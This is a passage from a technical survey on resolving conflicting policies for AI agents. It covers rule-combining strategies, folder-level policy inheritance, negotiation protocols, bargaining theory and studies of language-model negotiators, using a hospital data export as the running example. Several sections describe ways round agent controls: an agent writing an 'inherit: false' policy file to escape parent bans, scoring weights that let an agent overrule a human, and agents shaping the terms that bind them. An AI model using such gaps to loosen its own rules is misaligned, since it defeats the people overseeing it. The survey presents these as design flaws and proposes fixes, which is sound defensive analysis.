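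| Allow-overrides | Any rule that allows | Permit-overrides | Allowed |
| Highest priority first (the default) | The one with the highest number | First-applicable | Denied |
| Most specific wins | The one with the narrowest scope, then the highest number | None | Allowed |

Raising the permission's priority to 200 changes the third answer to "allowed" as well. Once the privacy officer approves the export, the ban no longer applies and all four strategies allow the export.

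Deny-overrides is the safest of the four, but it lets any department's ban stop everyone else's work. Microsoft suggests allow-overrides for organisations that want explicit permissions to act as exceptions to a general ban. That would be risky for the hospital, because the study's permission would also override a ban on exporting the data of patients who have withdrawn their consent.

Priorities work only if the people who choose the numbers coordinate. Every rule has priority 0 unless its author sets another number, and the specification doesn't define which rule wins a tie. Scope labels can also be confusing. From broadest to narrowest, they are "global", "tenant", "organization" and "agent", where "organization" means a unit within the organisation. If someone at the hospital labels the hospital-wide ban "organization", the ban counts as more specific than a rule that a single team has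 labelled "tenant".

In XACML, policy authors choose a combining algorithm for each policy and each set of policies. First-applicable follows the order in which the rules appear, not a priority number. Only-one-applicable returns Indeterminate when two policies cover the same request, so it treats the overlap as an error to fix. If the engine can't evaluate a ban and a permission also applies, XACML's deny-overrides returns Indeterminate, not Permit. In Microsoft's toolkit, by contrast, a ban whose condition refers to a missing field doesn't match, so deny-overrides ignores it.

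Cedar's only strategy is that a prohibition always beats a permission. Rego has no built-in strategy for permissions and prohibitions, so the policy author writes one, for example by allowing a request only if the set of denials is empty. The order of separate Rego rules makes no difference, and Open Policy Agent reports an error if two of them give a single-valued result different values. Joshi and colleagues are therefore mistaken in stating that Open Policy Agent settles conflicts by the order in which it loads policies.

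### Can a study override the hospital's ban?

Microsoft's toolkit lets each folder in a code repository have its own policy file. When an agent acts in a folder, the engine collects the policy files from that folder up to the top folder and merges their rules into a single list. Microsoft's *ADR 0014* (2026), a short record of a design decision, guarantees that no file lower down can weaken a denial set at the top. A team that needs an exception has to get it from whoever owns the top-level policy.

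The rules in the May specification do not deliver this guarantee. Suppose the hospital and the study have these two files:

```yaml
# hospital/governance.yaml
rules:
  - name: no-export
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: eq, value: export_dataset}
    action: deny
    priority: 100

# hospital/heart-study/governance.yaml
rules:
  - name: partner-export
    condition: {field: recipient, operator: eq, value: partner-university}
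    action: allow
    priority: 200
```

The merge protects the ban only against a rule with the same name. If the study had called its rule `no-export`, the toolkit would have dropped that rule. Because the names differ, the merged list contains both rules, sorted by priority. The engine checks `partner-export` first, finds that it matches, and allows the export without checking the ban.

Choosing deny-overrides would help only if the engine first collected every matching rule, but the specification requires the engine to stop at the first match. It does not explain how this requirement fits with the four strategies. Another clause states that a denial from any source blocks the action, but in this example a denial does not block it.

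The study can also add the line `inherit: false` to its file, which makes the engine ignore all the files above it. *Proposal* (Siddique, 2026), the design document for folder-level policies, gives an example in which the top-level policy forbids agents to run shell commands, a sandbox folder sets `inherit: false` and allows every tool call, and the stated result is "ALLOW". However, the same document lists as a security invariant that a parent's denial cannot be changed. Siddique took the idea of stopping inheritance from ESLint, a program that checks code style, where ignoring a parent's settings does little harm.

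A study's file can loosen the rules by accident. The default action for requests that match no rule comes from the lowest file, and it is "allow" if that file doesn't set one. If the hospital's file denies by default and the study adds a file without a default, requests in the study's folder that match no rule are allowed. The folder rules also apply only when a request includes a file path, and a request to send data to a university may not include one.

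Microsoft has fixed the first of these problems in an early test version of the toolkit's 5.0 policy layer. According to Microsoft, a child's permission can no longer cancel a parent's denial if their conditions overlap, whatever the rules are called. An export to the partner university meets both conditions, so the hospital's ban would now hold. The new engine cannot detect a missing parent file because, as Microsoft explains, the toolkit merges the files beforehand and gives the engine only the finished policy. Microsoft's description of the package does not cover `inherit: false`, so the hospital should test whether that setting still removes its ban.

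An agent that can write to its own folder could add a policy file there and free itself from the rules above. The test version keeps the compiled rules outside the agent's workspace, so the agent cannot change them between the merge and the check, but the source files may still be inside it. The hospital could make these files read-only for agents and have its build system reject `inherit: false` unless the hospital's policy owner has approved it.

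Microsoft's *Tutorial 35* shows a safer arrangement, in which the security chief, a platform team and an application team each own one file. The security chief bans exports of personal data, and the program that loads the files explicitly selects deny-overrides, so the application team cannot override the ban with a higher priority number. But each file has to name its parent in a line beginning with `extends`. A team that omits this line loses the ban, much as it would by forgetting to copy the rule, which is the mistake the tutorial aims to prevent.

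The same question arises in ordinary cloud administration. In Google Cloud, if a folder denies a value that a project inside it allows, the denial applies. But if the folder turns on a yes-or-no restriction that the project turns off, the project's setting applies. An administrator who knows only the first rule could believe that a restriction is in force when it isn't.

### Named rankings in AgenticRei

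Joshi and colleagues object that neither an evaluation order nor a priority number has any meaning of its own. In AgenticRei, a separate rule, called a meta-policy, ranks two other rules by name. For the hospital it could look like this:

```turtle
hospital:ApprovalOverBan a metapolicy:RulePriority ;
    metapolicy:greaterPriority hospital:ExportWithApproval ;
    metapolicy:lesserPriority hospital:ExportBan .
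```

Joshi and colleagues give the example of an organisation that bans the export of regulated datasets. A second rule permits an export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy, and a meta-policy ranks this permission above the ban. The engine refuses the export if the agent has no credential or has one from a different issuer.

The ranking affects only these two rules, while a higher priority number might also override bans that its author never considered. Auditors can look up the ranking by name, and a higher authority can control who may change it. The mechanism also works for duties. In the payments example, a second meta-policy ranks the exemption for certain customers above the duty to report large cash transactions.

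Joshi and colleagues say simpler engines cannot express this policy, but a policy writer can get the same decisions by writing the exception into the ban. The hospital's Rego rule does this with `not approved`, and Cedar has an `unless` clause for it. In Cedar, each new exception means editing the ban, so its owner will normally see the change. But in AgenticRei, someone can add a permission and a ranking without touching the ban, so the hospital has to guard the rankings as carefully as the ban itself.

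The printed example is also too permissive, because it checks who issued the credential but not what the credential is for. A certificate of completed privacy training from the same authority would meet the condition, and one valid approval would open every regulated dataset. The permission also needs conditions on the dataset, the recipient and the expiry date, like the line in the hospital's Rego rule that ties an approval to one dataset.

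### Defeasible logic

A ranking doesn't always have to come from a person. In defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, most rules hold only until a stronger rule defeats them, and in some versions a specific rule automatically defeats a general one. Take these two rules, where ⇒ means "normally leads to":

*r*₁: export, patient records ⇒ deny

*r*₂: export, patient records, approved ⇒ allow

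Every request that meets *r*₂'s conditions also meets *r*₁'s, but not the other way round. So *r*₂ is more specific, and the engine allows an approved export. If two rules conflict and neither is stronger, neither conclusion follows, and under default-deny the engine refuses the request. A policy author can also rank two rules directly, as in AgenticRei.

This differs from the toolkit's most-specific-wins strategy, which compares the labels that authors attach to rules and ignores the conditions. Comparing conditions avoids mislabelling, but it makes the result depend on how somebody drafted the rules. Add the study's permission:

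*r*₃: research agent, export, heart study records, partner university ⇒ allow

All heart study records are patient records, so *r*₃ is also more specific than *r*₁. It defeats the ban, and the agent may export the records without approval. Now suppose the hospital had instead put the exception inside the ban:

*r*₁′: export, patient records, not approved ⇒ deny

Some requests that meet the conditions of *r*₃ have an approval and therefore don't meet those of *r*₁′. Neither rule is more specific, and the engine refuses the unapproved export. The other draft expresses the same intention but lets the data leave the hospital.

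Lawyers generally avoid this problem by looking at the rank of a rule's source before looking at how detailed the rule is, so a department could not escape a hospital-wide ban by writing a more detailed rule. Software can do the same if it knows the rank of each source, comparing detail only between rules of the same rank.

### Where a ranking gives no good answer

Refusing a request safely settles a conflict between a permission and a ban, because the agent breaks neither by not acting. When two duties conflict, however, not acting can break one of them. Suppose the hospital has exported the records, six months are nearly up, and the university's agent asks to delete them. If the engine refuses, the agent breaks the hospital's rule, and if the engine allows the deletion, the agent breaks the university's. Deny-overrides would always refuse the deletion, which favours the side that wants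 to keep the data. The engine could have avoided either breach by refusing the original export, but that would have prevented the study.

A ranking can determine which duty the agent should follow, but the other duty remains in force, and the agent breaches it unless a dispensation lifts it. The hospital can grant dispensations only from its own rules.

Rankings between pairs of rules can also form a cycle. Suppose a research funder wants the records kept for at least 24 months, and the university wants them deleted between months 12 and 18. No deletion date satisfies any two of the three parties. The contract between the hospital and the university ranks the hospital's limit above the university's, the university's own rules rank its limit above the funder's, and the funder's terms rank its minimum above the hospital's. Each ranking may be reasonable, but together they leave every rule outranked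 by another.

Software can find such a cycle quickly, but someone has to decide which ranking to drop. Priority numbers cannot form cycles because they place every rule on one scale, which means they also rank pairs of rules that nobody ever compared.

Precedence also rules out compromise. It can produce 6 months or 12, but not 9, even if both sides would accept 9. Microsoft's new policy layer goes a little further, because its policies can change an action as well as allow or deny it. For example, the hospital could have the engine strip names from a dataset before export, but only if someone has written that compromise into the policy in advance.

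### Ranking the agents that make the requests

Sometimes the rules agree and the agents' requests conflict. One agent may try to mark a clinic as closed while a receptionist marks it as open. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, propose a protocol in which people and agents submit the changes they want to make, and a policy engine approves, rejects or escalates each one. If two proposals conflict, the engine gives each a score:

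Priority = α × Authority + β × Trust.

Authority depends on the proposer's role, and trust is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects past performance. The engine also sets a maximum age for proposals, so an agent with outdated information cannot overrule a recent decision. The proposal with the higher score wins, and a person settles exact ties.

The weights α and β determine whether a trusted agent can overrule a person. Suppose staff have authority 2, agents have authority 1, and the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. A receptionist with a trust score of 0.4 gets 0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88, and an agent with a trust score of 0.9 gets 0.3 + 0.63 = 0.93, so the agent overrules the receptionist. This cannot happen if α is larger than β, because their authority values differ by at least 1 and their trust scores by at most 1. He and Yu leave the choice of weights to each system.

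If the engine escalates only exact ties, people will rarely see a conflict. Scores of 0.930 and 0.929 are practically equal, but the engine would decide between them by itself. Escalating any pair of scores within a margin, such as 0.05, would catch more of the doubtful cases.

He and Yu built a prototype that uses Cedar. To protect recent human decisions, one of its rules blocks an agent's change within an hour of a person's, but only if the agent's trust score is below 0.8. This rule would let an agent with a score of 0.85 reverse a manager's decision a minute later. In simulated tests, the engine rejected an agent's proposal that contradicted a human operator's and chose the more recent and more trusted of two agents' proposals. He and Yu give no error rates, and the tests mainly show that the engine follows its formula.

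### Sending the conflict to a person

An engine can escalate a decision when no precedence rule fits, but escalation is also a third outcome that must be ranked alongside denying and allowing. Claude Code ranks it between the two. The toolkit's four strategies rank only denials and permissions. Mavračić suggests marking some ethical obligations in a policy card as high priority, but the payments card's printed rules set no order between allowing a payment and escalating it.

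The engine also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. In the toolkit's May specification, if an adapter's settings require human approval, its standard check denies every tool call. The 5.0 test version sends the request to an approver and, according to Microsoft, denies the action if the approver doesn't respond in time. Denial is a sensible default for an export, which can wait, but a bad one for a deletion that the agent must complete by a deadline, because a late answer has the same effect as a decision to keep the data. A better model for such duties is the hospital discharge system that Arora and colleagues describe, which hands unanswered cases to the clinician on call.

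Even a prompt answer takes far longer than a policy check. Mavračić sets example targets for two of the policy cards. Clinicians should review half of all triage cases within 15 minutes and later judge 90% of the escalations necessary. For the payments agent, staff should handle 95% of escalations within an agreed time. A task that runs into four conflicts, each taking 15 minutes to settle, is delayed by an hour.

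The number of escalations can be a bigger problem than the delay. Suppose the hospital's agents make 10,000 requests a day and 1% of them raise a conflict that no precedence rule covers. Reviewing those 100 escalations at five minutes each takes more than eight hours, a full day's work for one person. If the share rises to 5%, the hospital needs five people. A reviewer with that workload may start approving requests without reading them, which removes the protection that escalation was meant to provide.

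However, one pair of rules may cause most of the escalations. If 80 of the 100 requests involve the export ban and the study's permission, the people responsible for those two rules can resolve the conflict once by changing a rule or adding a ranking, which leaves 20 cases a day for individual review. Such a change may loosen the policy for every later request, so it needs the same approval as any other loosening.

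A conflict between the hospital's rules and the university's has no single reviewer, so escalating it only brings in two people, one from each side, who have to agree on terms.

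## Negotiating terms between policies

Software can help two organisations agree on terms by comparing their policies, exchanging proposals and, within approved limits, choosing a compromise. Most methods for doing this predate agents built on language models.

Suppose the hospital's 6-month limit comes from the consent forms that patients signed, and the university's 12-month minimum comes from research rules that it cannot waive. Bargaining cannot resolve this conflict for identifiable records. But the hospital's limit doesn't apply to de-identified data, so the university could keep the data for 12 months or more if it accepts them in that form. The privacy officer would first have to confirm that the university cannot work out who the patients are.

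### Policy intersection in WS-Policy

WS-Policy, a 2007 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lets two programs compute the terms they both accept. A policy is a list of alternatives, each a set of requirements that apply together. In strict mode, two alternatives are compatible if every requirement in one has a counterpart of the same type in the other, and vice versa. Lax mode disregards requirements that a party has marked as ignorable. The software compares each of one party's alternatives with each of the other's and merges every compatible pair into a new alternative that contains all the requirements from both. If no pair is compatible, the result is empty.

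In W3C's example, one program supports either signing and encrypting selected elements of a message or signing and encrypting whole parts of it. The other supports either signing and encrypting whole parts or signing selected elements without encrypting them. The only option both support is signing and encrypting whole parts.

The hospital and the university could write their alternatives like this:

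| Form of the data | Hospital accepts | University accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Storage for at most 6 months | Storage for at least 12 months |
| De-identified | Storage for at most 24 months | Storage for at least 12 months |

The standard algorithm would report a match in both rows, because it compares the types of requirement and ignores parameters such as the number of months. The merged alternative for identifiable data would require the university to delete the data by month 6 and keep them until month 12. Developers can add a check that compares the months, but the standard doesn't require other programs to run it. With that check, only the row for de-identified data matches, with retention for 12 to 24 months.

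The result is a range, and the algorithm cannot choose a period within it. According to an earlier version on W3C's site, WS-Policy by itself "does not provide a negotiation solution".

### Trust negotiation: showing credentials in stages

Sometimes the terms are compatible, but one side lacks evidence that the other meets them. Suppose the hospital exports data only for studies that an ethics board has approved. The university can prove its study was approved by showing a credential, which is a statement digitally signed by the board. But the credential describes unpublished research, so the university shows it only to accredited hospitals.

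Winsborough, Seamons and Jones, in *Automated Trust Negotiation*, proposed giving each credential its own access policy. A party's software discloses a credential only after the other side has shown whatever that policy requires. The exchange could run as follows:

1. The university's agent asks for the dataset.
2. The hospital's agent asks for the ethics approval.
3. The university's agent asks for proof of accreditation.
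4. The hospital's agent sends its accreditation, which anyone may see.
5. The university's agent sends the ethics approval, and the hospital's policy engine grants access.

If the hospital showed its accreditation only to universities with ethics approval, neither side could go first. Winsborough and colleagues point out that a party can also cause a deadlock by protecting all its credentials with one policy, because every request then triggers the same counter-request.

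Two negotiation strategies, eager and parsimonious, both succeed whenever the access policies allow it. Under the eager strategy, each party sends every credential whose access policy the other has satisfied, whether or not it is relevant. Under the parsimonious strategy, the parties first exchange requests and then send only the credentials requested. This discloses fewer credentials, but the requests themselves can reveal what a party has.

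Later researchers doubted that the early designs were practical. Winsborough and Li, in *Towards Practical Automated Trust Negotiation*, criticise the designs for making unrealistic assumptions about how organisations write and store credentials. Koshutanski and Massacci, in *An Interactive Trust Management and Negotiation Scheme*, object that the parties need prearranged policies and sophisticated strategies.

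Trust negotiation can satisfy a condition in a rule, but it doesn't change the rule. After both sides have proved who they are, their retention periods still conflict.

### The messages of the Dataspace Protocol

Data spaces have a protocol for exchanging terms, which the parties write in ODRL. Salas and colleagues defined a way to compare a request with an offer in this language. *Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* (Dam, Krimbacher and Neumaier, 2023) gives an example of an ODRL policy that lets a company read up to 1,024 mebibytes of a file and requires it to anonymise the file and delete it before a set date. The hospital's terms could take a similar form.

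The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA) developed the protocol. IDSA's *Specification* calls the party with the data the provider and the party that wants them the consumer, and defines seven states for a negotiation between them. If the hospital is the provider, a successful negotiation could look like this:

| Sender | Message | New state |
|---|---|---|
| University | Contract request: de-identified data for 24 months | REQUESTED |
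| Hospital | Contract offer: the same data for 12 months | OFFERED |
| University | Acceptance of the offer | ACCEPTED |
| Hospital | Contract agreement, with the complete terms | AGREED |
| University | Verification of the agreement | VERIFIED |
| Hospital | Finalisation, with the hospital's own verification | FINALIZED |

A message changes the state only after the recipient acknowledges it. Both sides track the state, and if their records differ, the negotiation ends and they must start a new one. Either side can also end the negotiation, which moves it to the seventh state, TERMINATED. The data become available only after finalisation.

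The university could counter the 12-month offer with a new request, say for 18 months, which would return the negotiation to REQUESTED. The hospital could then send another offer or go straight to an agreement. The protocol defines how the parties exchange proposals but not what they should propose or when they should concede, and its states don't limit the number of rounds.

This sequence comes from the 2024-1 edition. An Eclipse Foundation working group has since taken over the protocol, and the foundation's *Dataspace Protocol* (2025) describes the 2025-1 edition as stable.

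### What deployed software does with a counter-offer

Organisations join a data space through a connector, a program that negotiates contracts and controls transfers. Eclipse Dataspace Components (EDC) is a widely used open-source connector. Its documentation is inconsistent about counter-offers. According to the *Control Plane* page, both parties can propose altered terms, as people would in a negotiation. But according to a note further down, if the consumer sends a policy that differs from the provider's, the negotiation fails and ends in the TERMINATED state.

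Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested the version of EDC made for Catena-X, the car industry's data space. Using the real connector software in a test installation, they sent five requests with altered terms, four asking for more than the provider had offered and one asking for less. Each time, the provider's connector returned an agreement containing its own published policy, and the consumer's connector rejected it because it differed from the request. The three successful negotiations all ended on exactly the terms the provider had stored.

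Catena-X's guide *How To Conclude Data Exchange Contracts* (2024) had described the same limit. A consumer could only accept or reject a provider's terms as a whole, though according to the guide, future releases would add counter-offers. More than two years later, the connector that Lee and Lee tested still did not negotiate terms. Companies in Catena-X bargain outside the software instead. They can sign a separate contract and refer to it in the policy they post.

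"Contract negotiation" in data spaces currently mostly means accepting or refusing a posted offer, but other designs leave room for more. IDSA's *3.4.3 Contract Negotiation* describes a simple exchange without counter-offers and a fuller one that can include human input, with automatic negotiation as a possible extension. The dataLOFT connector calls a separate contract service at each change of state to determine whether to proceed. An operator could replace that service with a bargaining program, but someone would have to write it.

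A provider can still give the other side some choice. According to the manual for Eclipse Dataspace Components (EDC), the same dataset can appear in the catalogue several times with different policies. The hospital could post one offer for 12 months with patients' exact ages and another for 18 months with only age bands. The privacy officer would approve both in advance, and the university would pick one. If the offers differed only in length, the university would always pick the longest, so the hospital has to make the longer one less attractive in some other way.

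Lee and Lee regard the lack of counter-offers as a safeguard. If the provider's software accepted altered terms, an agent could help write the rules that bind it. They would let agents draft terms but leave publication to a person. Software that negotiates needs a similar limit, so the connector should reject any terms outside the approved range.

### Choosing terms with the Nash product

When several options are acceptable to both sides, bargaining theory offers ways to choose among them. Each party first excludes the options that violate its hard limits, then assigns each remaining option a value, here between 0 and 1. It also needs a fallback value, which is how good the outcome would be for it if the talks failed.

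The hospital and the university are deciding whether to keep de-identified data for 12, 18 or 24 months. The hospital prefers a shorter period because the risk of someone identifying a patient grows with time, while the university prefers a longer one so it can repeat its analyses. If they don't agree, the hospital will run a smaller study alone and the university will use a public dataset. Each values its fallback at 0.3.

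In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks:

(*h* − *d*_h) × (*u* − *d*_u),

where *h* and *u* are the values of an option to the hospital and the university, and *d*_h and *d*_u are their fallback values.

| Storage period | Hospital's value | University's value | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.3 = **0.09** |
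| 18 months | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| 24 months | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

The parties therefore settle on 12 months. The values in each row add up to 1.2, so maximising their sum would produce a tie. The product favours the option that divides the gains most evenly. The option it selects also doesn't depend on the scale each party uses. If the university rated its outcomes from 0 to 100, all three products would be 100 times larger and 12 months would still win, but the sum would favour 24 months.

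Nash proved that only this solution satisfies four conditions:

- No other option is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Two parties in identical positions gain equally.
- The parties' choice of scale has no effect.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen has no effect.

(The proof assumes that the parties could also agree to a lottery between options, which would not change the result here.)

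Critics have mainly attacked the last condition, because a rejected option can still show how much a party has given up. Here, 12 months gives the hospital its full possible gain of 0.3, but the university only 0.3 of a possible 0.5, or 60%. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should get the same share of its greatest possible gain. Of the three options, 18 months comes closest to this, giving the hospital 67% and the university 80%. Choosing between the two rules is a judgement about fairness, so the organisations have to make it before their software starts to bargain.

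### Where the values come from

A policy sets hard limits but usually assigns no values to outcomes, so someone has to decide how much worse 18 months is than 12. One standard method is to ask about gambles. If the privacy officer considers 18 months as good as a coin toss between the best outcome (worth 1) and the worst (worth 0), then 18 months is worth 0.5 to the hospital.

People don't answer such questions precisely, and small errors can change the result. If the officer had valued 18 months at 0.53, its product would be 0.23 × 0.4 = 0.092, and 18 months would win. The software can guard against this by varying each value slightly and, if the winner changes, asking a person to decide.

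Fallback values depend on facts outside either policy, such as whether the university can find another partner, and they can change during the talks. They also affect the outcome as much as the limits do, so the person who approves an agent's bargaining range should also approve its values and fallback. The agent should not be able to change them.

### Why misreporting pays

The university can improve its result by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal. Suppose it reports a fallback of 0.5 when the true figure is 0.3:

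| Storage period | Hospital's gain | University's reported gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 18 months | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.04** |
| 24 months | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The winning term is now 18 months, which raises the value of the university's outcome from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers the hospital's from 0.6 to 0.5. The university would do even better with a bigger lie. If it reported a fallback of 0.65, 12 months would no longer be acceptable to it, and 24 months would beat 18 months by 0.015 to 0.01.

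The hospital can also exaggerate its fallback. If it reports 0.55 while the university reports 0.65, no option beats both reported fallbacks. The talks then fail and each side gets its true fallback of 0.3, although all three options would have been better for both.

A better formula would not fully solve this. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. In general, no procedure can ensure that both report honestly, take part voluntarily and complete every worthwhile trade, unless an outsider adds money. The hospital could ask for evidence of a high fallback, such as a signed offer from another data provider. Organisations that deal with each other regularly also have a reputation to protect, unlike an agent that negotiates once with a stranger.

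### What offers reveal

Each answer in a negotiation reveals something about the policy behind it. Suppose the longest period the hospital would accept is a whole number of months from 1 to 24. An agent that halves the range with each proposal needs at most five answers to find that limit. To prevent this, the hospital could limit the number of requests or answer every unacceptable request with the same posted offer.

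A party's behaviour in a negotiation can reveal a secret even if the party discloses no credentials. In an example from Winsborough and Li's *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation*, Bob has a credential that proves he has a low income, and his software shows it only to registered nonprofits. Alice has no such credential. When a property website called SwampLand asks both for proof of low income, Bob's software replies that the site must first prove it is a nonprofit, whereas Alice's negotiation fails. The site can infer from this difference that Bob has a low income.

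Their remedy is an acknowledgement policy, which a person applies to a sensitive attribute whether or not they hold the credential for it. Alice and Bob would then both ask for proof of nonprofit status, and the site would learn only that both consider their income private. The method works only if people with nothing to hide use it too, so Winsborough and Li suggest that whoever defines an attribute should publish a default policy for it. Similarly, if the hospital's agent demands special approval only when a dataset contains psychiatric records, the demand reveals that the records exist, so the agent should demand approval for every request that mentions psychiatric data.

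A neutral mediator could receive both sides' values in confidence and announce only the result. Cryptography can also hide some of the inputs. *Privacy enhanced automated trust negotiation* describes a scheme in which a user obtains a resource without revealing the attribute values that qualify her, while the provider keeps its policy secret. But no method can hide what the outcome itself reveals. If the mediator announces 18 months, the university learns that the hospital prefers 18 months to no deal.

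### Deadlock

Talks can fail even when every option is better than no deal. If the hospital insists on 12 months and the university on 24, each may keep waiting for the other to give way.

In 1930 the economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for deciding which negotiator should concede next. Each party takes what it would lose if it accepted the other's offer and divides that by what it would lose if the talks broke down. The party with the lower ratio makes the next concession, because a breakdown would hurt it more relative to accepting the offer.

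| Offers on the table | Hospital's ratio | University's ratio | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 24 months | 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 | The university, to 18 |
| 12 and 18 months | 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 | The university, to 12 |

The parties arrive at 12 months, as they do with the Nash product, and John Harsanyi later showed why the two methods give the same result. But both sides have to know each other's values, or trust a mediator who does, and the university can again gain by exaggerating its fallback.

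A deadline is simpler. The hospital and the university could give their agents five rounds or two days to agree, then pass the last two offers to the people responsible. Nothing is exported until those people agree, which favors whichever side minds the delay less.

### More than two parties

For any number of parties, the Nash product is the product of all their gains. Suppose a research funder joins the talks with the same values and fallback as the university. The products become 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 for 12 months, 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032 for 18, and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 for 24, so 18 months now has the highest product. The university could get the same result without a funder by registering two of its departments as separate parties. The participants therefore must agree on who counts as a party before they bargain.

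Researchers have studied a similar problem on social media, where a group photo can affect the privacy of everyone in it. If two people want to publish the photo and a third wants only friends to see it, a majority vote exposes the third person, while a veto lets any one person overrule the rest. In 2016, Jose Such and Natalia Criado proposed a method that estimates how willing each person is to concede in the situation. In a user study, its solutions matched what people did more often than earlier methods' solutions did.

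The number of possible deals also grows quickly. If the people in the photo must decide separately for each of 20 potential viewers, there are more than a million combinations. Such and Michael Rovatsos, also in 2016, developed shortcuts that search only some of the combinations, and found that one of these shortcuts was fast enough for practical use and gave nearly optimal results. Hospitals and universities would have fewer viewers to consider but more kinds of terms. Ten terms with three options each produce 59,049 possible contracts.

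### People affected by the deal

Bargaining rules count only the gains of the negotiating parties. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, in which the university keeps the data for 24 months with full postcodes. This means less work for the hospital and more useful data, so the hospital values the option at 0.7 and the university at 0.9. Its Nash product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, far higher than any other option's. But full postcodes make patients easier to identify, and the calculation leaves out their losses.

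Options that violate rights the parties may not trade have to be removed before the bargaining starts. Some harms break no rule, and for those the hospital could give a patient representative a seat in the negotiation. Any option the representative considers worse than no sharing would be dropped. The patients' interests could still be traded away among the remaining options, so a veto protects them better. However, a veto could block a study that may benefit future patients, who also have no representative.

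### Carrying out the agreed terms

Once the hospital and the university agree on 12 months, each must turn the agreement into rules that its software enforces. The hospital must add a permission for this export to its policy, and the university must add a duty to delete the data at the end of month 12. The new permission loosens the hospital's policy, so a person must have approved either the permission itself or the range it came from.

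The connector will not de-identify the data because, as Lee and Lee explain, EDC controls whether a transfer happens but does not change what it contains. They built a component that removes protected fields, in their case the names of trading companies, before the data reach a language model. It worked in all 105 ordinary test cases but failed in all seven of the harder cases they could score, where the protected value appeared outside those fields, such as in free text. A doctor's notes could expose a patient's name in the same way.

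The meaning of "de-identified" can also change after the parties have agreed. It depends on a list of which fields identify a patient, and that list may be kept outside the contract. Lee and Lee made six edits that only moved a field into a less sensitive class. All six changed which requests their model of the system allowed, although the policy text stayed the same. The hospital and the university should therefore include the list in the agreement and treat any change to it as a change of terms.

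Once the data have left the hospital, it cannot force the university to delete them. Dam and colleagues class deletion as a duty that a provider can check only afterwards, using information from the consumer or a third party. The agreement should therefore specify what proof of deletion the university must supply, and when.

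## Language models as negotiators and interpreters of conflicting rules

Bargaining formulas need numerical limits and values, but organisations write most of their requirements as prose. A language model can read that prose, draft a counter-offer and explain it to the other side. But it can also agree to terms that nobody authorised, or resolve a contradiction between two rules without telling anyone.

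### Bargaining between two small models

Agents from different organisations can already exchange messages through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google announced in 2025, and reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Both standards specify how messages travel, but not what makes a negotiated outcome good. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, took three criteria from economic theory to fill this gap:

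- *Efficiency* is the total value the agents get from a deal, divided by the highest total possible.
- *Individual rationality* means that no agent ends up worse off than it would be without a deal.
- *Strategy-proofness* means that no agent can gain by misreporting how much something is worth to it.

In the first task, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent values a unit of A at 2 points and a unit of B at 1, and the other has the opposite preferences. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150 points, for a total of 300. If each takes all of the good it prefers, the total is 400, so the even split looks fair but is only 75% efficient.

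The agents bargained in free conversation, in a fixed message format, or in the same format with a verification layer that checks each message before delivery. The layer rejects offers that come after the deadline or allocate more than 100% of a good. It flags an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, but still delivers it. Albayaydh and Zhao ran each setting 30 times with each of two small models, with the same model on both sides.

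| Average efficiency of the deals (standard deviation) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% (10.2) | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Fixed format | 75.8% (15.2) | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Fixed format with verification | 78.2% (8.3) | 82.8% (5.8) |

In free conversation, the agents did about as well as an even split. The fixed format helped only the larger model. Verification hardly changed the averages. It nearly halved the spread for the smaller model, but the larger model's spread fell so little that chance could explain it. Every negotiation in the fixed format ended in a deal, compared with 93% of the larger model's free conversations and about 97% of the smaller one's. Albayaydh and Zhao give no figures for individual rationality, but this task barely tests it because almost any share is better than nothing.

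The second task was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent that values the item at 90 has no reason to bid any other amount, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The agent with the highest valuation still won every time, because the next-highest valuation was 65.

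The auction in Albayaydh and Zhao's study is strategy-proof whoever bids, although they conclude that strategy-proofness depends on the model. The smaller model did not reliably act in its own interest. Against a rival bidding 95, a bid of 100 would have won the item at a loss of 5. An organisation that changes the model behind its agent should therefore test its bargaining again, even if the protocol stays the same.

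In a third task, three agents had six rounds to agree on who would do which of five jobs. All three had to accept the same allocation, and they succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. The result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that success with two parties doesn't guarantee success with three.

### Exchanging messages and choosing among posted offers

*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes an exchange through which people's personal agents can send each other calls for proposals, offers and acceptances. A gateway checks each sender's identity and the format of each message. In a 12-hour test with 12 agents, the exchange carried 9,672 offers with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds.

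However, the agents in these tests were Python scripts that did not use a language model. The results show that the exchange can carry the messages, but not whether models can reach good agreements through it. In the two-minute runs with the strictest setting, the logs contain no acceptances. LLM-X's "acceptance policies" only determine how long an agent waits for offers before choosing one.

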